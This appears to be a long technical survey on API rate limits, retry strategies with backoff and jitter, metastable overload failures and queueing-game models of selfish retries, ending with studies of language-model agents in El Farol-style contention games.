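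In *DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*, Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De ran 30 agent sessions, each making 11 calls to an OpenAI model, behind their own limiter, which allowed 20 requests per minute. Sessions that waited and retried independently were refused 1,798 times, compared with about 300 times for sessions in a shared queue. When sessions started at regular intervals, the independent ones finished in 745 seconds on average, compared with 729 for the queued ones. When sessions started in clusters, the independent ones were faster, at 601 seconds compared with 648. Six times as many refusals made little difference to how quickly the work was done, as one would expect if a refusal wastes an attempt but no capacity.

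The order of service mattered more. When the queue gave priority to sessions with the fewest calls outstanding, the average for regular starts fell to 479 seconds. The sessions followed fixed programs, so the experiment tests the limiters and not what a selfish agent would choose.

### Agents that share one quota

A server can count clients separately only if their requests carry something that distinguishes them. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026) call this a partition key in their draft web standard, *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*. The key might represent a user, an application or a resource.

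Many providers count requests from several clients against one limit. OpenAI sets its limits for organisations and projects, not for individual users, and some groups of models share a limit. According to OpenAI's *Error codes*, a client that keeps getting refusals should check how much the rest of its team is using. GitHub adds together the requests that different apps make for the same user. If an app with an allowance of 15,000 requests per hour makes 10,000, it still has 5,000 left, but the user's personal access tokens, which have an allowance of 5,000, have none. According to Binance's *LIMITS*, the cryptocurrency exchange counts API requests by IP address, so ten agents behind one office connection share a limit even if each has its own API key.

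Pricing and intervention, the two remedies that Canzian and colleagues designed, require an operator who can tell who made each attempt. An API provider can tell which customer sent a request, but it often can't tell which of that customer's agents sent it, in which case the customer has to track that itself.

Anthropic lets a customer cap the rate at which each workspace, a subdivision of its account, uses tokens (pieces of text). In its example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens per minute caps one workspace at 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. If a firm gave each of ten agents its own workspace and a tenth of the quota, the agents would no longer compete, because none could take another's share by sending more requests. However, whatever an idle agent left unused would be wasted. Anthropic allows workspace caps that add up to more than the organisation's total,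 which reduces this waste but makes the agents compete again at busy times.

### What an agent can see before it asks

A Wi-Fi station can detect whether the channel is busy now, while an API client mostly relies on its last response. OpenAI and Anthropic attach headers (lines of data sent with a response) that give the limit, the amount remaining and the time until the allowance is full again. These headers give more information than the binary signal Yalcinkaya and colleagues describe, which is either success or a 429 error. But they report only the total for the account and don't show which other agents are about to send a request. If ten agents all read that one request remains, all ten may send one.

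Polli and colleagues warn clients that a positive remaining quota doesn't guarantee service, because a server may lower the quota or refuse requests anyway. GitHub lets clients check their hourly allowance without using any of it, but not their secondary limits, which include the cap on concurrent requests. OpenAI may also refuse requests because traffic has grown too fast, even if the client is within its limits. Its rule of thumb is that clients above a million input tokens per minute should increase their traffic by at most 50 percent every 15 minutes. A sudden burst from one agent could therefore cause other agents' requests to be refused while their shared account still has quota.

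Retry-After is the most useful signal for a selfish agent. Anthropic states that retries before the given time fail, so an agent gains nothing by retrying earlier. When the time is up, all the waiting agents have an incentive to retry at once. Polli and colleagues point out that many clients may come back at that moment, and suggest that servers vary the times slightly. OpenAI tells clients to treat the time as a minimum and add a small random delay.

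An agent that wants to be first will add a shorter delay than the others, like a Wi-Fi device that cheats by using a short contention window. At an ordinary limiter, this race decides who gets served but doesn't reduce the number of requests served. The agents could also use the common reset time to take turns, for example by having agent number 3 wait three extra seconds. Each agent would then depend on the others to wait their turn.

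A short wait doesn't help an organisation that has reached the monthly spending cap of its Anthropic tier, because requests fail until the next month unless Anthropic raises the cap. These requests return a 429 without a Retry-After header, whereas requests that exceed a spending limit set by the customer don't return a 429.

### What a refusal costs, and who pays

In the channel games, a penalty for each attempt restrains a sender because that sender bears it. API providers also penalize failed requests, but the penalty often falls on everyone who shares the account.

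OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards the per-minute limit, and its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* adds that continual resending can prolong the problem. Microsoft counts all requests to Graph, its API for data such as mail and files, and keeps recording a client's usage while refusing its requests. Polli and colleagues let each server decide whether to count unsuccessful requests. Anthropic's documentation mentions no rule for counting them.

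If ten agents share a quota equally, an agent that uses one unit on a useless request bears only about a tenth of the loss. This charge against the quota resembles the cost *c* in the theory, but it discourages the sender much less.

The effect of counting refused requests on total service depends on the limiter. Under a fixed window, it changes nothing, because the allowance has already run out and the next window starts from zero. Under a sliding window, it can create a collision trap, in which service stops completely even though the server has capacity to spare. Suppose the server accepts a request only if fewer than 60 requests, served or refused, arrived in the previous minute. Ten agents that each send 12 per minute make 120 attempts per minute. After the first 60 successes, the count never falls below 60, and every request fails. If one agent stops, the other nine still make 108 attempts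 per minute, so six of the ten would have to stop before any request succeeded.

A token bucket can have the same success rate formula as slotted ALOHA. Suppose the bucket holds one permit, takes a second to fill, and loses its contents at every request, including refused ones. A request then succeeds only if no other request arrived in the second before it. If the agents together send *G* requests per second at random moments, the success rate is *G*·e^(−*G*) per second, or about 0.15 per second at *G* = 3.

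OpenAI and Microsoft do not specify how their limiters count refusals, so we can't tell from their rules alone how close a real API comes to either example. Microsoft's developer blog describes a milder effect. Each retry counts against the quota, so an application completes fewer requests for the same quota, and it gets the most done by staying just under the limit.

The Retry-After header can also get agents out of the sliding-window trap. If the other agents wait as instructed, an agent that keeps sending delays everyone's recovery, including its own, so it does better to wait too. But if the others ignore the header, an agent gains nothing by waiting alone.

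Some operators go further and block clients. Cloudflare, which provides network services for websites, allows 1,200 API requests per user in five minutes, and a user who exceeds that loses all API access for the next five minutes. Ten agents sharing one user's allowance can send a total of 240 requests per minute. If they send 260, they reach the limit after 4.6 minutes and are then blocked for five. Assuming that the count restarts after the block, they complete about 125 requests per minute, so exceeding the limit by 8 percent nearly halves their throughput.

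This block deters small violations better than large ones. An agent that sends slightly more than its fair share of 24 requests per minute completes fewer requests, because it loses more to the block than it gains from the extra requests. If the others stay at 24, the agent completes more than it would at 24 once it sends more than about 51 per minute. At 200 per minute, it completes 73, while each of the others drops to about 9.

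Clients that keep sending after a refusal may face longer bans. GitHub may ban their software, and Binance blocks their IP address for two minutes to three days, depending on how often they have offended. One agent can therefore cut off nine others that share its address and obeyed the rules, much as the blockade in Nadav's protocol hurts every remaining sender.

The chat service Discord temporarily restricts an IP address that produces 10,000 invalid requests in ten minutes. Errors with status code 429 normally count toward that total, but Discord excludes those caused by a limit on a shared resource, so they don't count against a program when others may have caused the crowding.

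### When refusing uses up the server

Even a limiter that charges nothing for refusals needs some computing power to issue them. Let serving a request take one unit of work and refusing it take *r* units. A server with *C* units per window that receives *n* requests and serves *s* of them does *s* + *r*(*n* − *s*) units of work. If demand exceeds capacity and the server deals with every arrival, then

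*s* = (*C* − *nr*)/(1 − *r*),

until this reaches zero at *n* = *C*/*r*. For *C* = 10:

| Requests in the window | Served if *r* = 0.1 | Served if *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 9.1 |
| 500 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

With *r* = 0.1, every nine additional requests reduce the group's total answers by one. An individual client still gains by asking until demand reaches 100, when the clients fall into a collision trap. As on the channel, penalizing each client for its own attempts would give it a reason to leave.

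O'Reilly's *Handling Overload*, a chapter of a book by Google engineers, describes how a server can become overloaded while spending the vast majority of its processor time rejecting requests. Google's solution was to have clients limit themselves. A client program that has had many recent requests rejected caps its own traffic, and requests above the cap fail before they reach the network. This works for programs that Google controls, but the operator of a public API can't count on customers to install such a cap.

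Nottingham and Fielding allow servers to drop connections instead of sending 429 errors, because each error takes resources to send. Dropping connections reduces *r* but leaves the client without a Retry-After time. Keranen, writing about the equivalent status code in the CoAP protocol, notes that well-behaved clients are likely to retry when a server silently drops their requests. An overloaded server may also be unable to reply.

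*Systems at capacity*, an engineering essay by nelhage, describes a more extreme case. Each packet that reaches a software router can interrupt its processor. If enough packets arrive, the router spends all its time handling the interruptions and forwards nothing. nelhage recommends limiting the number of requests in progress and holding the rest in a queue.

For language-model APIs, *r* is probably small, because a model may take seconds to compute an answer, while a limiter can refuse a request after checking a counter. If a refusal takes one ten-thousandth as much work as an answer, a server with *C* = 10 stops serving only at 100,000 requests per window. The limiter may also run on separate machines, so that refusals use none of the model's computing time. For an agent's tools, *r* can be much larger. When the request is a quick database lookup, checking the sender's identity and composing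 a refusal may take half as much work as answering. With *r* = 0.5, the same server stops serving at 20 requests per window, twice its capacity.

OpenAI's error codes help distinguish an exhausted quota from an overloaded server. A client that exceeds its rate limit gets status 429, while a client whose chosen model is temporarily overloaded gets status 503 with the code server_is_overloaded. One organisation's agents can restore their own quota by sending fewer requests, but this may do little for a server that thousands of other customers are using.

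### Answers that arrive too late

On a channel with short collisions, wanting fresh data gives an agent a reason to collide. A rate limiter removes that reason, because a refused request doesn't cut short the request in progress. An agent therefore gains from sending a request only through the chance that the server will answer it.

The type of limiter can still greatly affect freshness at the same throughput. Suppose ten agents share 60 requests per minute. Under a fixed window, each agent has a reason to send early, because if it spread its requests over the minute while the others sent theirs at once, the allowance would be gone after its first request. If each agent gets six answers in the first second and none for the next 59, the average age of its latest answer is about 29.5 seconds. With a token bucket that releases one permit per second, each taken by a random agent, the average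 age is 9 seconds. If the agents take strict turns instead, it is 4.5 seconds.

A sliding window can preserve the burst, because requests that arrived together also drop out of the count together.

Queues raise a different problem when a request contains a reading, because the reading ages while it waits. A request for a price avoids this if the server looks up the price on reaching the request. Suppose each of the ten agents submits a new reading as soon as the server has handled its last one. The server takes the agents in rotation, and each reading is nine slots old by the time the server reaches it, so the average age is 13.5 slots instead of 4.5. Letting each agent replace its waiting reading with a newer one would bring the average back to 4.5.

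A long queue can also be as bad as the collision trap. If requests arrive faster than the server can handle them, the queue keeps growing. Suppose agents give up after 60 slots but their old requests stay in the queue. Once the wait exceeds 60 slots, the server is always busy, but every answer arrives after its agent has stopped waiting. One agent that holds back doesn't shorten the queue enough to change this. Discarding expired requests solves the problem.

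Queues reduce competition for the immediate quota when some of the work can wait. OpenAI offers delayed processing with completion windows of two or eight hours, and its limit on such jobs caps the amount of text in the queue. Large batches of requests sent this way don't count against the limits for immediate requests. Anthropic's equivalent can hold between 200,000 and 500,000 requests, depending on the customer's tier. An agent that summarizes an archive can use these queues and leave the immediate quota to an agent that tracks prices. The queues don't suit the price tracker, because the data in its request would be hours old when the model processed it.

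An overloaded service may also save work by answering from an out-of-date local copy, as O'Reilly describes. An agent that counts completed requests would record this as a success, even though its information might be no fresher than before.

Agents that need fresh information often poll, or repeatedly check whether anything has changed. Microsoft warns that constant polling makes refusals more likely, and recommends change notifications, which the server sends when there is something new. An agent that receives notifications can wait to make a request until there is a change to fetch.

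## Retrying after a refusal: models and simulations

A client whose request fails must then decide whether to retry immediately or wait. Most client programs use exponential backoff, doubling the wait after each failure, usually up to a maximum. Many also randomize the wait, which engineers call jitter. Wi-Fi's random countdown combines backoff and jitter.

### Why backoff needs jitter

Suppose a server can answer two requests per second, and refusing the rest uses none of that capacity. In second 0 it refuses ten clients. If each client waits 1 second before its first retry, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 before later ones, the clients still unanswered return together in seconds 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, and the server answers two of them each time.

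Under the second rule, each client draws its wait at random: 1 or 2 seconds after the first refusal, 1 to 4 after the second, and 1 to 8 after the third. The table compares the two rules using one plausible set of draws.

| Second | Retries without jitter | Answers | Retries with jitter | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
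| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 31 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 17 | 10 |

The server could have answered all ten clients by second 5. Without jitter it takes until second 31, because doubling the waits spreads the waves of retries further apart without breaking them up, leaving the server idle between waves.

Language-model APIs may be especially prone to clients retrying at the same time, according to tianpan.co's *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (2026). When a shared token allowance runs out, the API immediately refuses the requests that follow, so those clients start waiting almost together, whereas requests to an ordinary service that slows down time out at different moments.

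The same thing can happen when programs restart. Vercel's *Exponential backoff* reports that during a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, tasks restarted without randomized backoff and overloaded a shared database. Recovery took about 2 hours and 40 minutes in the us-central1 region, compared with about 40 minutes elsewhere.

### Brooker's simulation

The best-known test of jitter is *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015) by Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services. Brooker simulated clients that all start at the same time and try to write to the same database row. If several writes overlap, only one takes effect and the other clients must retry. He measured the total number of requests and the time until every client had succeeded.

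The simulation compared four kinds of backoff. In this table, *w* is the wait that doubles after each failure, up to a maximum:

| Variant | Actual wait | Result among the four |
|---|---|---|
| No jitter | *w* | Most requests, longest time |
| Full jitter | Random, from 0 to *w* | Fewest requests |
| Equal jitter | *w*/2 plus a random time up to *w*/2 | Slightly more requests than full jitter, and much slower |
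| Decorrelated jitter | Random, from the starting wait to three times the previous wait | More requests than full jitter, but slightly faster |

A fifth option is to retry without backoff. In *The default jitter*, cosmo-grant reports that full jitter took about 2.5 times as long as retrying without backoff, but used about a third as many requests. So the group finished soonest when no client waited. When writes overlap, one client still succeeds, as with a receiver that has capture, so rapid retries waste requests without stopping progress. If *N* clients always retry at the same time and one succeeds each time, they need *N*(*N* + 1)/2 requests in total, which is 55 for ten clients and 5,050 for a hundred.

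Clients in Brooker's simulation follow the rule they are given. The results show which rule an engineer should choose for a whole fleet, but not whether a client would choose it for itself.

Full jitter also produces some very short waits. cosmo-grant logged a third wait of 0.0 seconds and a fifth of 0.8 seconds, where doubling alone would have given 4 and 16 seconds. A client that drew its wait this way could retry before a server's Retry-After time had passed.

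### Would a selfish client wait?

In the ten-client example, suppose client A retries every second while the other nine back off without jitter. In second 1, A competes with all of them and has a one in five chance of an answer. If it gets none, it is alone in second 2 and certain to get one. On average, A waits 1.8 seconds and sends 1.8 retries. If it had backed off like the others, it would have waited an average of 11.4 seconds and sent an average of three retries.

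When A ignores the backoff rule, it doesn't hurt the others on average, because it mostly uses a second when the server would have been idle. If all ten clients retry every second, the server answers everyone by second 5, after the same 30 retries as before. When refusing requests uses none of the server's capacity, backoff without jitter is worse for every client than no backoff.

With jitter, the rule nearly halves the number of retries, so the clients as a group benefit from following it. But a client that retries every second while the others use jitter gets its answer in about two seconds. The average wait across all ten clients can't fall below three seconds, because the server answers only two requests per second, so this client now gains at the others' expense.

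AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* warns the company's own engineers that retries are "selfish", because the client uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. Whether a client acts on that warning depends on what it loses with each retry.

### A game of retries at a busy server

Queueing theorists have studied how often customers retry when each retry carries a penalty. In *On optimal and equilibrium retrial rates in a queueing system*, Hassin and Haviv (1996) compare how often selfish customers return to a busy server with the optimal rate. They derive the simplest case in full in a later book, *To Queue or Not to Queue*.

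Customers arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a single server takes a random time averaging 1/μ to serve each one. A customer that finds the server busy leaves and keeps retrying until it is served. Between retries, it does not see whether the server is free or how many others are waiting to retry. Each retry costs *r*, and each unit of waiting time costs *C*. The gaps between retries are random, and the customer chooses only η, its average number of retries per unit of time.

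The load is ρ = λ/μ, the fraction of time for which the server is busy. If the customers cooperated to minimize their total cost, they would retry at the rate

η* = √(*C*μ/*r*),

which doesn't depend on the load. A higher load makes customers wait longer and retry more times, and these two effects leave the best balance unchanged. The equilibrium rate is

η_e = [*C*ρ + √(*C*²ρ² + 8μ*Cr*(1 − ρ)(2 − ρ))] / [4*r*(1 − ρ)],

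which is always higher than η* and grows without limit as the load approaches 1.

If *C*, *r* and μ all equal 1, the best rate is one retry per average service time, and the equilibrium rate simplifies to (2 − ρ)/(2(1 − ρ)). For a customer that finds the server busy on arrival, the averages are:

| Load | Rule | Retry rate | Wait, in service times | Retries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
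| 50% | Cooperative | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | Selfish | 1.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 90% | Cooperative | 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | Selfish | 5.5 | 11.8 | 65 | 77 |
| 99% | Cooperative | 1 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 99% | Selfish | 50.5 | 102 | 5,150 | 5,252 |

Selfishness raises customers' costs only slightly when the server is half loaded. At 90 percent load it nearly doubles them because customers send many more retries, even though they wait less.

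The two rates differ because a customer that gets in first makes somebody else wait. At 90 percent load, if everyone else retries once per service time, a customer that retries 4.3 times per service time cuts its average wait from 20 service times to about 5.6 and its total cost from 40 to about 30. When the others speed up too, most of this advantage disappears, but everyone still bears the cost of the extra retries. Hassin and Haviv add that a retry harms others less the longer the customer has waited since it last saw a busy server, because fewer customers are likely to be waiting by then. A customer that ignores this harm therefore returns too soon.

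Selfish customers also retry more often the busier the server is, which is the opposite of exponential backoff. The model can't be used to test backoff itself, because its customers don't remember how many times they have failed. Hassin and Haviv leave open what the equilibrium would be if customers could time their retries freely.

As with an ordinary rate limiter, the result is wasted requests rather than a collision trap, because refusing requests doesn't reduce the server's capacity.

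Hassin and Haviv show that a toll on each retry, or a payment to customers for their waiting time, can bring the selfish retry rate down to the best one. With the costs above, the required toll is ρ/(1 − ρ), which rises from 1 at half load to 9 at 90 percent load.

Later models give customers more realistic choices. *A Model of Rational Retrials in Queues* (Cui et al., 2015) lets them decide whether to retry at all. *Strategic behavior and optimization in a hybrid M/M/1 queue with retrials* (Kerner and Shmuel-Bittner) adds an ordinary queue with a limited number of places.

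### When delay doesn't reduce the load

Backoff helps a server through a short burst by moving some requests to a quieter time, but in a long overload there is no quieter time. In *What is Backoff For?*, Brooker (2022) argues that during a long overload, backoff helps only if there are few clients and each finishes one request before starting another. Such a client sends fewer new requests while it waits.

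On a website with a million visitors, however, new visitors don't know that earlier ones have backed off, so first requests keep coming at the same rate and the postponed retries add to them. A service that starts a new AI agent for every incoming task is like this website, while an agent that waits for a tool's reply before taking its next step is more like the first kind of client.

Retries can also multiply as a request passes through several layers of software. AWS describes a call that goes through five layers and ends at a failing database. If each layer tries three times, the load on the database rises 243-fold. AWS calls this three retries per layer, but three retries after a first try would raise the load 1,024-fold.

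### Overload that outlasts its cause

In the worst case, retries keep a server overloaded after the original problem has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gives a general account of these metastable failures, in which a temporary shock starts a feedback loop that keeps the system in a bad state after the shock ends. Brooker (2021) thinks the paper overstates its novelty, since control engineers and others already knew this kind of problem well. Abramson had foreseen a similar loop on the ALOHA channel.

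*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the loop with a server that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Interference from other programs cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to fail, clients retry, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400.

Whether this overload lasts depends on how the server treats the excess. If it answers 1,000 requests in time and quickly refuses the other 400, those 400 return with 700 new ones. The load falls to 1,100 in the next round and then to 800, which is within the server's capacity. But if a long queue has built up, the server may spend its capacity on requests whose senders have already stopped waiting. All 700 new requests then fail, their senders retry once, and the load stays at 1,400.

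Huang and colleagues produced a failure of this kind in a MongoDB database running on three servers. Clients sent about 6,200 requests per second, waited up to 3 seconds for each answer, and retried up to four times. The experimenters cut the main server's processing power by 80 percent for ten seconds and then restored it. Attempts rose to about 20,000 per second, while successful requests fell 90 percent, to about 600 per second. The database still hadn't recovered when the experiment ended after 500 seconds.

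Small changes prevented the failure. The database recovered when the cut was 78 percent instead of 80, or lasted nine seconds instead of ten. It also recovered from the original cut when clients sent about 30 percent fewer requests.

These clients followed a fixed program, but selfish clients would have had little reason to act differently. Some requests still succeeded, so a client that stopped sending them would have given up its remaining chance of a response.

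Such failures also happen in commercial systems. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 probable metastable failures, more than half of them sustained by retries. In December 2021, for example, a planned expansion overloaded a network at AWS. Connections timed out, clients retried, and the disruption lasted more than nine hours. Companies publish reports mainly on serious outages, so the survey can't show how often retries cause trouble that engineers fix quickly.

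### Retry budgets

A retry budget limits the number of retries, which backoff alone doesn't do. In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, Brooker (2022) describes a budget in which each client keeps its own token bucket. A successful request adds, say, a tenth of a token, and each retry uses a whole one. The client can retry nearly every failed request while failures are rare, but if most requests fail, the bucket empties and the client mostly stops retrying.

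If half of all requests fail at random, a client that retries up to three times succeeds with 94 percent of its requests, but sends 1.9 times as many as it would without retrying. A retry budget greatly reduces this extra load, but far fewer requests succeed. Once a client with a budget has used up its initial tokens, it succeeds with about 53 percent of its requests and sends only 5 percent more than it would without retrying.

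Brooker simulated 100 clients and compared this budget with no retries, three retries, and a circuit breaker, which stops all retries when a client's failure rate passes a threshold. The budget worked almost as well as three retries when failures were rare, and added much less load when failures were common. The simulated service fails at a fixed rate regardless of load, so the simulation measures the extra traffic but doesn't test whether a budget would end a metastable failure.

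Budgets work less well when many clients each send only a few requests. Brooker divided the same traffic among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients. With more clients, each one finished its work before emptying its bucket, and the clients together behaved more and more as if they had no budget. Short-lived AI agents could have the same problem if each starts with a full bucket. Sharing one budget would solve it, but the agents would need to coordinate.

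Since 2016, AWS has included a retry budget in the software kits customers use to call its services. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the default mode combines this budget with backoff and jitter. An optional adaptive mode can also delay first requests, and adjusts the client's sending rate based on how often the server has throttled its requests.

Both modes run on the customer's side, and the customer can change the settings, so they depend on goodwill, or at least on people leaving the defaults alone. A firm whose agents share one quota has a reason to enforce a retry budget, because its agents' retries crowd out one another. That reason disappears when a firm competes with strangers for the same server, because a client that drops its budget succeeds more often as long as the others keep theirs.

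One client without a retry budget does little harm. If every request times out in the example with 700 new requests per second, clients with budgets stop retrying. If the remaining clients retry each request once, the load stays above 1,000 requests per second only if they send more than 43 percent of the new requests. If they retry four times, 11 percent is enough. Each client has little effect on whether the server recovers, so it has little reason to limit its own retries to help.

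An operator can break the loop without the clients' help by keeping its queue short. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulate a server that handles ten requests per second and normally receives five. Clients wait 5 seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests per second, the server stayed overloaded for the remaining 30 minutes of the simulation with a queue capacity of 150 requests, but recovered with a capacity of 35.

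The difference comes from how long a full queue takes to clear. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so every answer comes too late, and retries can turn five new requests per second into 30 attempts per second. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so clients are still waiting when their answers arrive. Even if some clients retry constantly, the server keeps doing useful work at its full rate, provided that refusing the excess requests takes little work.

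## Experiments with language-model agents that must attempt or hold back

The simulated clients in the retry studies follow fixed programs. Several research groups have instead let language models decide whether to make an attempt or hold back, often in a game where players choose whether to go to a bar that may be crowded.

### The El Farol game

The El Farol game, which the economist Brian Arthur introduced in 1994, is named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Each week, *N* people decide separately whether to go to the bar, knowing only how many went in earlier weeks. In the classical version, which *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes, a guest gains from going if attendance stays within a limit and loses if the bar is more crowded than that.

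In the El Farol bar game, going to the bar corresponds to an attempt, and a crowded bar corresponds to an overload. Crowding spoils the evening for everyone who goes, so the game is closer to a collision channel than to an ordinary rate limiter, which still serves requests up to its capacity. If the bar has room for one guest and staying home has a payoff of zero, the game is slotted ALOHA with a penalty for failed attempts.

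Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran 43 such games of 30 to 100 rounds, each with three or four agents and a capacity *C* of one or two. They told each agent the number of players, the capacity, the attendance in the last five to ten rounds and its own past results, and asked it to score as many points as possible. They did not let the agents communicate or tell them that the other players were language models. Most agents also had a short personality description. The optimist's, for example, told it to expect that the bar would not be too crowded.

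The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For comparison, Mori and Johnson calculated what would happen if each player attempted with probability *C*/*N*, which makes average demand equal capacity.

| Game | Players | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|---|
| Four players, capacity 2 | Random, probability 1/2 | 31.25% |
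| | Smaller models | 53.8% |
| | Larger models | 72.5% |
| Three players, capacity 1 | Random, probability 1/3 | 25.9% |
| | All risk-averse | 25% |
| | All contrarian | 70% |
| | All trend-following | 81% |
| | All optimistic | 89% |

The three-player game has the same capacity as a collision channel with three senders, and an overload in the game corresponds to a collision on the channel. Changing the personality description alone raised the collision rate from about the level expected from random choices to a collision in nearly every round.

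Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable models can make overload worse, but they acknowledge that their runs don't isolate the effect of size. The number of players, the capacity, the personalities and the method of adding randomness varied between runs along with the models. The 72.5 and 53.8 percent figures have no confidence intervals. All the populations with a single personality used the larger models, so the effect of personality might differ in smaller ones. Mori and Johnson also warn that the behaviour may depend on their exact wording.

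In some runs, a program reversed the model's final choice 15 percent of the time to keep the agents from getting stuck. With this rule, three agents whose models always chose to attempt would overload 94 percent of rounds, which is not far above the optimists' 89 percent.

### Similar reasoning or too many attempts

Mori and Johnson's explanation for the overloads is that language models reason alike. If agents read the same attendance figures in the same way, they tend to attempt in the same rounds. For *N* agents that each attempt with probability *p*, and whose choices have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of total demand is

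*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

With four agents and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 60 percent higher than for independent agents. When average demand equals capacity, a larger variance generally means more overloads.

However, their own measurements suggest that the optimists and trend-followers in the single-personality runs overloaded the resource mostly because each agent attempted in most rounds, and less because they picked the same rounds. Their index of diversity, which equals 3 when the choices of three agents are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical, was between 2.88 and 2.98. This corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.14 or less.

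### What the score rewarded

An agent scored +1 if it attempted and there was no overload, or if it held back and there was one. Otherwise it scored −1. This rule changes the incentive to attempt. The table shows the best choice for one of three agents when the capacity is 1, depending on how many of the other two attempt. The last column assumes instead that holding back is worth nothing.

| Others who attempt | ALOHA with free attempts | Mori and Johnson's score | Classical El Farol payoffs |
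|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attempt | Attempt | Attempt |
| One | No difference | No difference | Hold back |
| Both | No difference | Hold back | Hold back |

Attempting is weakly dominant in ALOHA with free attempts, but not under Mori and Johnson's score, which gives an agent a point for staying out of an overload. If all three agents attempt, each scores −1 and could score +1 by holding back alone, so the collision trap is not an equilibrium. A similar outcome is still an equilibrium. If two agents attempt and the third holds back, nobody is served, but neither of the two gains by stopping, because it would then lose a point for staying away from a resource with room.

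In another equilibrium, all three agents randomize. If each attempts with probability *t*, an agent that attempts wins when both others hold back, with probability (1 − *t*)², and an agent that holds back wins when both others attempt, with probability *t*². These probabilities are equal when *t* is 1/2, and the resource is then overloaded in 50 percent of rounds. For four agents and a capacity of 2, the same calculation gives *t* = 0.65 and overload in 57 percent of rounds.

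Those are fairer benchmarks for agents whose only instruction is to score points. Mori and Johnson chose *C*/*N* because their concern was infrastructure safety, and they note that a probability of 1/2 produces more winners in the three-player game. The smaller models' 53.8 percent is unremarkable compared with equilibrium play, but the larger models' 72.5 percent is still high, as are the rates for three of the four personalities.

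Selfishness can't explain those high rates. Three agents that each attempt 80 percent of the time overload the resource in about 90 percent of rounds, roughly as often as the optimists did. Against two such opponents, an agent that always held back would win 64 percent of rounds, and one that always attempted would win 4 percent, so the optimists were giving up points. They most likely did so because they followed their personality description and expected an uncrowded bar.

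These agents overloaded the resource even though they were rewarded for staying away. They would probably overload it at least as often if restraint earned nothing, but testing that would take a different experiment. To test for the collision trap, the experiment would have to score 1 for getting served and 0 for every other outcome.

### How long agents went without service

Mori and Johnson also sorted their 154 agents into three groups by behaviour. In this table, the service rate is the attempt rate minus the rate of attempts that met an overload.

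| Group | Share of agents | Attempts per round | Times served per round | Longest spell without service, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 35 |
| Aggressive | 27% | 0.59 | 0.38 | 10.6 |
| Conservative | 25% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 73.5 |

The longest spell without service is the closest measure in these results to the age of information. If three agents share a capacity of 1 and each attempts with probability 1/3, each succeeds in about one round in seven. Its average age is then 5.75 rounds, and its longest spell without service in a hundred rounds is about 20. If an agent goes 73 consecutive rounds out of a hundred without service, its average age is at least 27 rounds. The comparison is rough because the groups mix different capacities and an agent in a 30-round game can't have a spell longer than 30 rounds.

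The agents that held back most had the stalest results. A Conservative agent attempted in one round out of five, and about nine in ten of those attempts hit an overload caused partly by others. Three agents went a hundred rounds without being served. At the other extreme, three agents attempted in every round and never got through, as would happen to every sender in a collision trap.

Personality had a strong influence here too. Of the agents described as risk-averse, 58 percent were Conservative, while almost three quarters of the optimists and trend-followers were Opportunistic.

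Two figures from Mori and Johnson's four-player experiments cannot both be right if they describe the same runs, which casts doubt on the headline comparison of model sizes. Of the 20 larger-model agents, 19 belonged to the Aggressive group, whose members took part in an overload in only 21 percent of rounds on average. But if 72.5 percent of rounds had three or four attempts, the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54 percent of all rounds.

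### Seven small models and a forecast

A follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), used seven agents built on six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Johnson had in mind devices such as the monitors and infusion pumps in a hospital ward, which may share one wireless channel and cannot hold a large model. Capacity ranged from 1 to 6, and scoring was the same as in the earlier experiment.

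The models had a narrow job. Each received a list of recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4", and predicted the next number. A separate program added up the probabilities that the model gave to numbers within capacity. An agent with a disposition of 1 attempted with that probability, one with a disposition of 0 did the opposite, and the others fell in between. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

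1. Every agent attempts at random with probability *C*/*N*.
2. All agents use the same model and adjust their dispositions according to their scores.
3. The agents use different models and always follow their forecasts.
4. The agents use different models and adjust their dispositions.
5. In addition, agents with similar dispositions form groups, which influence their members.

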